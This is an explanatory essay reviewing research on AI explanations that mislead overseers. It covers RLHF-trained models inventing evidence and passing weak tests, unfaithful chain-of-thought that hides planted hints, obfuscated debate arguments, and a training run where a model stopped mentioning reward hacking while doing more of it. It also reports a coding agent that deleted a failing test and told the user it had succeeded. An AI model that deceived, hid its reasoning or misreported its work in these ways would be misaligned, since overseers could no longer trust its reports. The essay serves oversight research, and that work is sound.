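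*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and larger version of the study, also used trivia, and one of its published examples has the wrong answer. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classifies a correct explanation, that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash, as deceptive. The analysis would have counted anyone persuaded by that explanation as deceived, even though they had learned something true. This error does not affect the 2025 results, which come only from the headlines, but it shows how a mistake in the answer key can distort such a measurement.

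In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) use "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. For each of 500 common-sense questions, they picked a wrong answer only slightly worse than the right one and told three models to convince the reader of it. Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was, on a scale up to 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with ChatGPT.

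The two smaller rises deserve little weight because the ratings given before any explanation differed by as much as 0.78 across the three cases, even though the wrong answers were the same. The crowd workers also rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every explanation argued for a wrong answer.

### Training on approval

In all these experiments, someone told the AI to argue for the wrong answer. Ordinary training might produce the same skill without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the chatbot's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to imitate their judgements, and the chatbot learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they are well argued, the training rewards good arguments for wrong answers.

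In the best-known experiment on this, now mainly of historical interest, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences and once with one built from judgements of this task. They had no such judgements for programs. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the second model for passing the two easiest tests of each program.

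They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes and the passage for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes and the ability to run them. Correctness barely changed with training. The evaluators' judgements changed a good deal:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
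|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance, even though they were making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

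Training made the model's wrong outputs harder to catch. The model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, but after training it kept to one side and invented more believable evidence. Its wrong programs were more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on running tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but usually failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

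Wen and colleagues also ran the training with a perfect reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every official test. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the questions, the model's arguments were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. This uncertainty would be awkward in a product, but it is more useful than confident approval when an answer is doubtful.

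Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the code and found that the reward model for the questions never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. In their reruns of the original set-up, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

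They then repeated the training for the general reward with the full passages and a newer model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original. They did not rerun the human evaluations, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

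The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the team's paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

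This dispute doesn't affect the human results, since the evaluators did have the passages and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. The experiment shows what can happen when whatever gives the reward can't check the answer, but not that standard training usually has this effect. An overseer should still worry about that case, because people want AI advice most on questions they can't check themselves.

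Later work with a different set-up supports the same conclusion. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also made paltering, vague "weasel words", empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common. These last measurements describe how the model wrote, so they don't show how many readers it misled.

### Checking every step and missing the fault

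Careful reading usually means taking an argument one step at a time and looking for a step that fails. An example with invented figures shows how that can go wrong. A hospital asks an AI whether to move all its patients to a new surgical method, and the AI replies:

1. Last year the hospital's surgeons treated 1,000 patients with the old method and 1,000 with the new one.
2. The old method succeeded in 670 cases and the new one in 820.
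3. The same surgeons used both methods and judged success in the same way.
4. With this many patients, a gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be luck.
5. So patients do better with the new method, and moving everyone to it will raise the success rate.

The overseer looks up the records and finds that the first three statements are true. A statistician confirms the fourth. The fifth seems to follow, but it is false, because the surgeons had used the old method for most of the difficult cases:

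| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Severe cases | 480 of 800 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All cases | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

The old method did better with both mild and severe cases. Its overall success rate was lower only because most of its patients were severely ill. If these rates held for all 2,000 patients, 1,400 operations (70%) would succeed with the new method and 1,550 with the old one. Last year, when both methods were used, 1,490 succeeded.

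The AI left out how the surgeons chose a method for each patient. The wording of step 5, "Patients do better with the new method", hides this omission because it has two meanings. It is true that the patients who had the new method did better, but false that a given patient would do better by having it. A reader can confirm the first meaning from the records and then accept a recommendation that depends on the second.

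### Which planted faults readers catch

Readers are much worse at noticing what is missing than what is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one situation, as a picture and a short text, with an AI's moral judgement of it and the reasoning behind that judgement. Some of the reasoning had no errors. In the rest, the researchers had planted an omission (a missing premise or step), a contradiction, or an invention (a detail found in neither the picture nor the text). Each person said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

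| Planted fault | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers found no error in 84.5% of the clean examples and in 60.6% of the examples with an omission. Finding no error is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The ratio is 2.7 for contradictions and 2.5 for inventions. Readers who missed a planted fault agreed with the verdict about as much as readers of clean reasoning did.

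Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. The figure for omissions may therefore make readers look a little worse than they are. But people were told in the question to look for an error, and most overseers get no such prompt.

Confident wording also made readers less likely to report an error. When the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of readers reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The reporting rates seem to include examples with no error, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms.

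An overseer might ask another AI to look for what is missing. Six models given the same examples caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The wording of the request made a large difference. A general request to find errors caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean examples. A request that listed the kinds of fault to look for caught 79% of omissions, with the same false alarm rate. A request to look specifically for omissions caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean examples.

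Passing that last request is much better evidence that an explanation is sound than passing the general request. Half of the clean examples pass it and only a tenth of the faulty ones do, a ratio of 5, compared with about 1.2 for the general request. The drawback is that an overseer who uses it has to send back half of the sound explanations for another look.

Omissions also seem to be the most common fault in practice. Park and colleagues found that they were the main kind of error in the unedited reasoning of six models. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-5.2 counted the errors, with two people checking a sample, and models are unreliable at spotting omissions.

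### Premises out of reach, and questions that change

Park's readers caught two thirds of the inventions, but they had the picture in front of them. An invented fact looks like any other when the reader has nothing to compare it with. The people who discussed conspiracy theories had no practical way to check a dozen factual claims during a conversation. Even a source at hand may not help if time is short. In Wen's experiment, the trained model defended one wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The evaluator, who had the passage, agreed and gave the statistics as a reason.

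Technical detail can lead a reader to check the wrong thing. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI claiming that vaccine production is a leading cause of climate change because it uses lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating substances). A sceptical reader can look up both unfamiliar terms, find that manufacturers do use these processes, and may then feel that the explanation has passed a test. But the claim depends on whether the processes emit significant amounts of greenhouse gas, and there is no evidence that they do.

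An explanation can also answer a slightly different question from the one the overseer asked. Ajwani and colleagues give an example from a standard language task, in which a model has to say whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. The first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The first guarantees the second. Told to argue that the first neither guarantees nor contradicts the second, GPT-4 wrote that the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the clothes and the path.

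That is true, but it answers a different question, namely whether the second sentence is a complete summary. Ajwani and colleagues found this kind of reframing in more than 90% of the explanations for this task. They used another model to identify it, and they had told the explainers to be as convincing as possible, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. A reader can guard against it by writing down the question before reading the explanation, then checking that the last step answers it.

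The change can also happen gradually. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe experiments in which people argued opposite answers to physics questions in front of a judge. Dishonest debaters made vague statements early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. They also made claims that were each correct but misleading together. Barnes and Christiano countered both tactics by changing the rules of debate, but they could not counter a third.

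### Errors that nobody can locate

They called the third tactic the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater builds an argument so long that a few false steps are very hard to find among the true ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong and that there must be a mistake somewhere, but neither debater knows where it is.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Mathematicians can quickly prove that such a number is not prime without finding its divisors. Suppose a debater argues that it is prime anyway, by picking some large number X and making two claims: no number below X divides RSA-2048 (apart from 1), and no number from X upwards does (apart from RSA-2048 itself). Together the claims imply that RSA-2048 is prime, so at least one of them is false. To say which, the opponent would have to know roughly how large the divisors are, which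 is extremely hard to find out.

The debater can keep splitting the range into smaller pieces and claim that each piece contains no divisor. The claim is true for nearly every piece, so a judge who checks a few will almost certainly find nothing wrong, just as with an honest argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing it.

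Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long, because a list of unexplained claims about divisors doesn't look like a real proof. They were worried because they could build similar arguments, without that giveaway, for every physics question they were studying. In these arguments, the debater supports the wrong answer with a smaller claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on. Each claim sounds like something an honest expert might say, and the debater never has to find out which ones are false.

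According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater needs little computation to produce an argument for a false claim, but an honest opponent may need an enormous amount to refute it.

A judge who rejected every long argument in which each step has to hold would reject many honest ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of the physics questions, they had about 30 steps before they were halfway through. Suppose the full argument has 60 steps and the judge is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The judge may therefore have no objection to any step and still have little reason to believe the conclusion.

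A long argument is more trustworthy when its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes, for example because several separate lines of evidence support it. It is also more trustworthy when there is good reason to think the opponent would have found any flaw. But that is often hard to establish, because an honest opponent may have learned from experience to recognise wrong answers, which doesn't help them find the bad step in an unfamiliar argument.

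Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could recognise an obfuscated argument by checking whether it was what led the debater to believe the answer. This doesn't work reliably, because honest experts also give arguments that differ from their own reasons. An expert may know the answer to a physics question through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust, and so has to construct a longer argument that the layperson can follow.

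## Explanations that misreport how the AI reached its answer

An AI's explanation, like an expert's argument for a layperson, may not give the reasons that led to the answer. An overseer cannot find those reasons by looking inside the AI, because the answer comes from an enormous number of small calculations that nobody can read as a list of reasons. Researchers therefore supply one reason themselves, by planting a hint in a question. They check whether the hint changes the AI's answer, and then whether the AI's written reasoning mentions it.

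### One trial, step by step

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a single trial. In this invented example, the question is which planet spins fastest: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Neptune.

1. The tester asks the question as it stands. The model writes out its reasoning and answers B, which is right.
2. The tester picks one of the wrong options at random, say C, and asks again with a sentence added: a Stanford professor who is an expert in astronomy believes the answer is C.
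3. The tester compares the two answers. If the model still answers B, or moves to A or D, the trial ends there. If it moves to C, the tester counts the hint as having changed the answer.
4. The tester reads the reasoning from the second run. It may say that the professor is an expert and is probably right. Or it may say that Mars is small and light and therefore spins faster than the giant planets, with no word about the professor.

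Both pieces of reasoning in step 4 are unsound, but only the one about small planets is unfaithful. Running many trials gives a disclosure rate, the share of changed answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Step 3 is the weak point because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that even removing a comma can change an answer. A model that was wavering between B and C might have chosen C even if the professor hadn't been mentioned. The tester would then score its explanation as unfaithful for leaving out the professor, although there was no influence to disclose. Young ran each version of a question once, with the model's randomness set to zero, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Asking again with an irrelevant sentence added would show how often answers change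 for no relevant reason.

The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, they added biases to the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers followed these biases, but their explanations didn't mention them.

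### How often reasoning models disclose the hint

Those models reasoned in writing only when a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before answering, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) ran the same test on two of them with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a reader can't take length as a sign that the reasoning is faithful.

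Those rates are low, but they were probably an improvement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention planted cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 reasoning models from nine families, all either downloadable or available to outside developers. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from two standard collections, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, not counting a sixth kind of hint discussed below. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint. A looser check counted any passage with words such as "professor" or "answer key" as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

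| Hint: what the model reads | Answers changed | Disclosed, strict judge | Disclosed, looser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose this option itself in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags that look like an answer key give this option | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
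| Someone broke into the answer key and found this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's row shows that the disclosure rate depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but the strict judge found that it acknowledged relying on the professor only about half the time. A model might write that the professor says C, say it will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at C. An overseer who reads this usefully learns about the professor, but may also conclude that the model checked the professor's opinion and found it correct.

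Young suggests that models disclose the grader and the stolen key more readily because training has taught them to flag rule-breaking. That may be so, but the hint about the stolen key also told the model to use the information, which makes mentioning it more natural. The low figure for the earlier conversation may be partly due to chance. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with that hint, so answers that would have changed anyway could make up a larger share of them than of the changed answers for the other hints.

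The sixth hint always listed the target answer first among the options. It changed 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison because it added no words for a classifier to look for. An overseer is least likely to suspect influences like this that aren't stated in words.

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's study, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous standard of disclosure and possible updates to the model. A disclosure rate therefore applies to a particular model, hint and judge, not to AI in general.

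### What a clean-looking explanation is worth

An overseer can use disclosure rates to calculate a likelihood ratio for reasoning that shows no sign of having relied on an outside hint. When no hint influenced the answer, the reasoning will nearly always show no such sign. When a hint did influence the answer, the reasoning still did not disclose it 30.3% of the time in Young's experiment. The ratio is therefore at most 1 ÷ 0.303, or 3.3, which raises a 50% prior that the answer was uninfluenced to 77%. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% disclosure rate, the ratio is only 1.3 and the same prior rises to 57%. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the best model in Young's experiment, the ratio is almost 10 and the prior rises to 91%.

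Those figures assume that the overseer reads the whole reasoning trace. Many overseers read only the final response, and there the position is much worse. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint:

| Model | Disclosed in reasoning, strict judge | Hint words in reasoning | Hint words in final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
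| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

According to the strict judge, the other four models disclosed hints in 56% to 63% of cases. Across all 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final responses. Someone who sees only GPT-OSS-120B's response learns nothing from the absence of a hint disclosure, because its responses never disclosed one.

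Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a response of little more than a letter leaves no room to disclose how the model reached it. The practical consequence for the overseer is the same either way.

Something similar happens in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent had to update a set of tests. It noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its summary for the user it reported the tests as converted, with a green tick. A user who read only the summary would have had no reason to look for the deleted test.

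### Whether silence is the same as misreporting

Some researchers think the planted-hint test makes written reasoning look worse than it is. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any explanation in words has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They ran the test on three small models and, as usual, it counted at least 80% of the cases as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same cases, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, it must have depended at least partly on the reasoning. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their comparisons, and in 60% in one.

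They also had the models answer each question many times. If a model omits the hint only because it is summarising, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With hints in data tags or visual marks, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

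This is a fair point about what goes on inside the model, but it doesn't help an overseer much, because an overseer normally reads only one explanation. If every attempt has the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts will mention it about 90% of the time, yet 87 out of 100 explanations will still leave out the professor. Reasoning can also affect the answer without revealing what led to that reasoning. In the invented trial, the professor's opinion might have led the model to think up the argument about small planets, and the argument might then have led it to Mars. Deleting the argument would change the answer, so the argument would pass the test with the three dots, but a reader still wouldn't know that the professor had influenced the answer.

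Opinion in the field has moved in Zaman and Srivastava's direction. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind helped to move researchers away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful. Reasoning can be useful to someone watching for misconduct even if it omits a lot. If a model regularly uses a stolen answer key and four out of five of its traces mention the key, the monitor will catch it. But an overseer judging a single answer sees only one trace, which may be one that leaves the key out.

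*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses a variant of the method that plants the cue in the model's reasoning. The testers insert a made-up thought that the model should leave out something its answer would normally contain. For a question where Einstein would be an obvious answer, the thought may be that he should be left out because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name or, in the extreme version, because the model hates humans. The testers then check whether the model discloses this reason. They know the reason was in the model's reasoning because they put it there.

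### Penalising the confession

Disclosure can also get worse during training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer reward hacking, or by continuing to do it without writing about it. Training reinforces both behaviors because both raise the score.

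According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a great improvement.

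This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about them. Young also reports that Chen and colleagues had seen a more extreme case, in which a model that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

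An overseer applies the same pressure by sending back every explanation that admits to something awkward and approving the rest, if those decisions feed into training. When a newer version of an AI makes fewer such admissions in its reasoning, the overseer needs to check separately whether the AI's conduct has improved, for instance by inspecting the finished programs for shortcuts.

### Whether readers can tell

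The little evidence available suggests that readers may not be able to sense when an explanation is not the real one. In the exam experiment described earlier, the explanations that people most often rated helpful for seeing how the AI reached its answer came from a different AI.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. The AI's suggestions came with different kinds of explanation, including some where the researchers had told it to give a false account of its reasons. When participants rated each response separately, they trusted those with false explanations about as much as the rest, at close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked the responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations significantly lower.

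So people noticed a difference only when they could compare explanations, and an overseer usually has just one. The experiment also has a serious limitation, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They assumed, without checking, that the ordinary explanations were faithful. The people ranking the explanations may have noticed that a made-up reason fits a headline less well. If so, they would have nothing to notice in an unfaithful explanation that fits perfectly, such as the multiplication from an AI that had copied its answer, even when it was shown beside a faithful one.

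In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg measured directly what the AI had relied on. They deleted one sentence at a time from reasoning that two models had written for simple arithmetic problems, and had the model write the next part again. If a later sentence came out with a different meaning, it had depended on the deleted one. Then 80 people with university degrees saw a later sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one it depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and none reached 50%. Neither taking longer nor having a scientific education or experience with AI helped. On questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right about 40% of the time.

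One of their examples suggests a less alarming reading. In the problem, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the earlier sentence that led to it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model planned what to find first instead. The more natural choice is the sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the model could still read them there. So the participants failed to guess which remark set the order of the text, and the model got every one of these problems right. The experiment shows that readers have a poor idea of how one sentence leads to the next, but it is weaker evidence that they would misjudge why an AI recommended one policy over another.

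### Whether an argument's origin matters

Some would say that an overseer's approval needn't be affected if the AI's explanation is unfaithful and the overseer can't tell. On this view, an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it or why, and rejecting an argument because of its source is a fallacy. Herrewijnen and colleagues partly agree, recommending that people evaluate an AI's explanations as arguments and not as accounts of its reasoning. Yet they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers measure the validity of a model's reasoning separately from its faithfulness.

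The case for ignoring how the AI reached its answer is strongest when its explanation is a proof. For example, 7 × 13 = 91 shows that 91 is not prime, even if the AI copied its answer from a note. The reader can check the whole argument, and nothing outside it could change the result.

Even with a proof, someone has to choose what to prove. Suppose a company asks an AI to prove that its payment program never charges a customer twice for the same purchase, and the AI proves that the program never charges twice for the same order number. If the program sometimes gives one purchase two order numbers, customers will be charged twice even though the proof is correct. The AI may have chosen the narrower claim because it failed to prove the wider one, and a faithful account would have included that. But the company can find the gap without knowing the AI's reasons, by comparing the claim the AI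 proved with the one the company asked it to prove.

A business plan is different because no explanation covers everything that will decide whether it works. Suppose a bakery asks an AI where to open a second shop, and four sites have low rent, many passers-by and no rival nearby. On those facts, which the owner can check, each should make £80,000 a year. Other matters, such as a clause in the lease or roadworks next spring, appear in no explanation:

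| Site | Profit on the facts in the explanation | Effect of everything left out | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Street | £80,000 | +£20,000 | £100,000 |
| Market Square | £80,000 | none | £80,000 |
| Station Road | £80,000 | −£30,000 | £50,000 |
| Canal Wharf | £80,000 | −£110,000 | −£30,000 |

An AI that had weighed everything would choose North Street and might explain its choice by the rent, the passers-by and the lack of rivals. An AI that chose whichever site came first in the file could give the same explanation, and would average £50,000 if the order was random. The file might also contain a brochure from the landlord of Canal Wharf, who is advertising heavily because nobody will take the lease. An AI swayed by the brochure would choose Canal Wharf, the worst site, and would give the same three true facts as its explanation.

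The owner who approves the plan relies on the explanation for what is in the second column, and on whatever made the AI choose the plan for what is in the third. The third column is empty for a proof, because a proof leaves out nothing that could change the result. The more an argument leaves out that could change the result, the more it matters how the AI arrived at it.

Someone who thinks only the argument counts could reply that the owner should ask about the lease and the roadworks. Asking would help, since each matter the owner checks moves from the third column to the second. But the owner has to think of it first, and checking everything would take more work than choosing a site without the AI. If the explanation had mentioned the brochure, the owner would have known where to look. Even a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that the AI considered everything that matters. An AI might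 truthfully report that it had considered only the rent, the passers-by and the rivals. The owner would then at least know that nobody had considered the lease.

The owner can also run the planted-hint test in reverse, by removing the brochure from the file and asking again. If the AI now recommends North Street, the brochure probably made the difference, and an explanation that never mentioned it was unfaithful. Repeating the test a few times with and without the brochure would help rule out chance. This takes little effort, but it works only for influences that the owner suspects and can remove. If the landlord's advertising was in the AI's training data, the owner can't remove it, and would have to learn about the AI's leanings from how well its explanations predict its choices in other cases.

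## Testing by rederivation: reaching the conclusion again without the explanation

An overseer who can't tell what led an AI to its answer can still try to check whether the answer follows from the facts by rederiving it. This requires the overseer to produce each step rather than just accept it while reading, and they may find they can't supply a step that sounded fine in the AI's words.

### Four versions of the test

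A tester can make rederivation stricter by taking away more of the explanation. From the easiest to the hardest, the versions are:

1. *Restating.* The overseer closes the explanation, waits long enough to forget its wording, and writes the argument out from memory.
2. *Rebuilding.* The tester gives the overseer the question and the AI's premises, without the steps or the conclusion, and the overseer works out what follows.
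3. *A parallel problem.* The tester changes the facts so that the old answer may no longer hold, and the overseer solves the new problem by the same method.
4. *A fresh derivation.* Someone who has never seen the explanation gets the question and access to the records, and works out an answer.

Restating the argument shows only that the overseer remembers it. Rebuilding it shows that the overseer can get from the premises to the conclusion, although someone who has read the explanation already knows the conclusion and may steer towards it. Remembering the conclusion doesn't help with a parallel problem, which requires one of the abilities Hills lists, drawing the right conclusion from a different fact. A fresh derivation tests whether a person can reach the answer without the AI's premises and framing of the question, which an overseer borrows when restating or rebuilding. It doesn't show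 whether the overseer has understood the explanation.

A tester can score rederivation in the same way as approval. None of the experiments described below scored it this way, so they give no likelihood ratio for the test. Passing is still likely to be much more informative than failing. Suppose, using invented figures, that overseers rederive 30 of 100 right answers and 5 of 100 wrong ones. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises a 50% prior that the answer is right to 86%. Failing has a ratio of 70 ÷ 95, or 0.74, which lowers the same prior only to 42%, because overseers fail to rederive most answers, right or wrong.

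An overseer who gets stuck while rederiving the conclusion has learned little about the answer, but one who reaches a different answer, or finds a step that doesn't hold, has a specific objection that someone can check.

### An argument about fuel

A town can afford to replace either its vans or its cars, and asks an AI which choice would save more fuel. The AI replies:

1. The town has 100 vans and 100 cars, and each drives 12,000 km a year.
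2. New vans would go 12 km on a litre of fuel instead of 8.
3. New cars would go 30 km on a litre instead of 15.
4. So the cars would gain 15 km per litre and the vans only 4.
5. Replacing the cars will therefore save more fuel.

Even if the first three statements are true, the fifth does not follow from the fourth. The arithmetic in the fourth is correct, but extra distance per litre is not the same as litres saved.

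An overseer who restates the argument might write, "They all drive the same distance. The cars gain 15 and the vans gain 4, so replace the cars." This is an excellent summary that still contains the error.

An overseer who rebuilds the argument has a chance to find the error. A van needs 1,500 litres to drive 12,000 km at 8 km per litre and 1,000 litres at 12 km per litre, so replacing it saves 500 litres. Replacing a car cuts its fuel use from 800 litres to 400, which saves only 400. On these figures the town should replace the vans. But an overseer who remembers the AI's comparison of 15 with 4 may just repeat it. The tester can make that harder by requiring the rebuilt argument to end with litres a year, the quantity the question is about.

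For a parallel problem, the tester might ask which saves more fuel: a lorry that improves from 1 km per litre to 2, or a moped that improves from 50 to 60, if each drives 12,000 km a year. The AI's method picks the moped, because it gains 10 km per litre and the lorry gains only 1. But the lorry would save 6,000 litres a year, while the moped burns only 240 even before it improves. Extreme numbers work best because a bad method often gives the right answer in ordinary cases. For example, if the new vans had managed only 9 km per litre, the AI's method would have correctly picked the cars.

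A colleague who has never seen the explanation starts with the fleet's records and finds that 12,000 km is only the average. Each van covers 6,000 km a year and each car 18,000.

| Vehicle and source of the distance | Distance a year | Litres now | Litres after | Litres saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van, AI's premise | 12,000 km | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Car, AI's premise | 12,000 km | 800 | 400 | 400 |
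| Van, fleet records | 6,000 km | 750 | 500 | 250 |
| Car, fleet records | 18,000 km | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |

The town should replace the cars after all. The AI reached the right answer using false distances and an invalid step. The overseer who rebuilt the argument found the invalid step but reused the false distances, and so would have calculated correctly and still rejected the right answer. Only the colleague found that the distances were false, because the colleague looked them up.

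### What people discover when they have to explain

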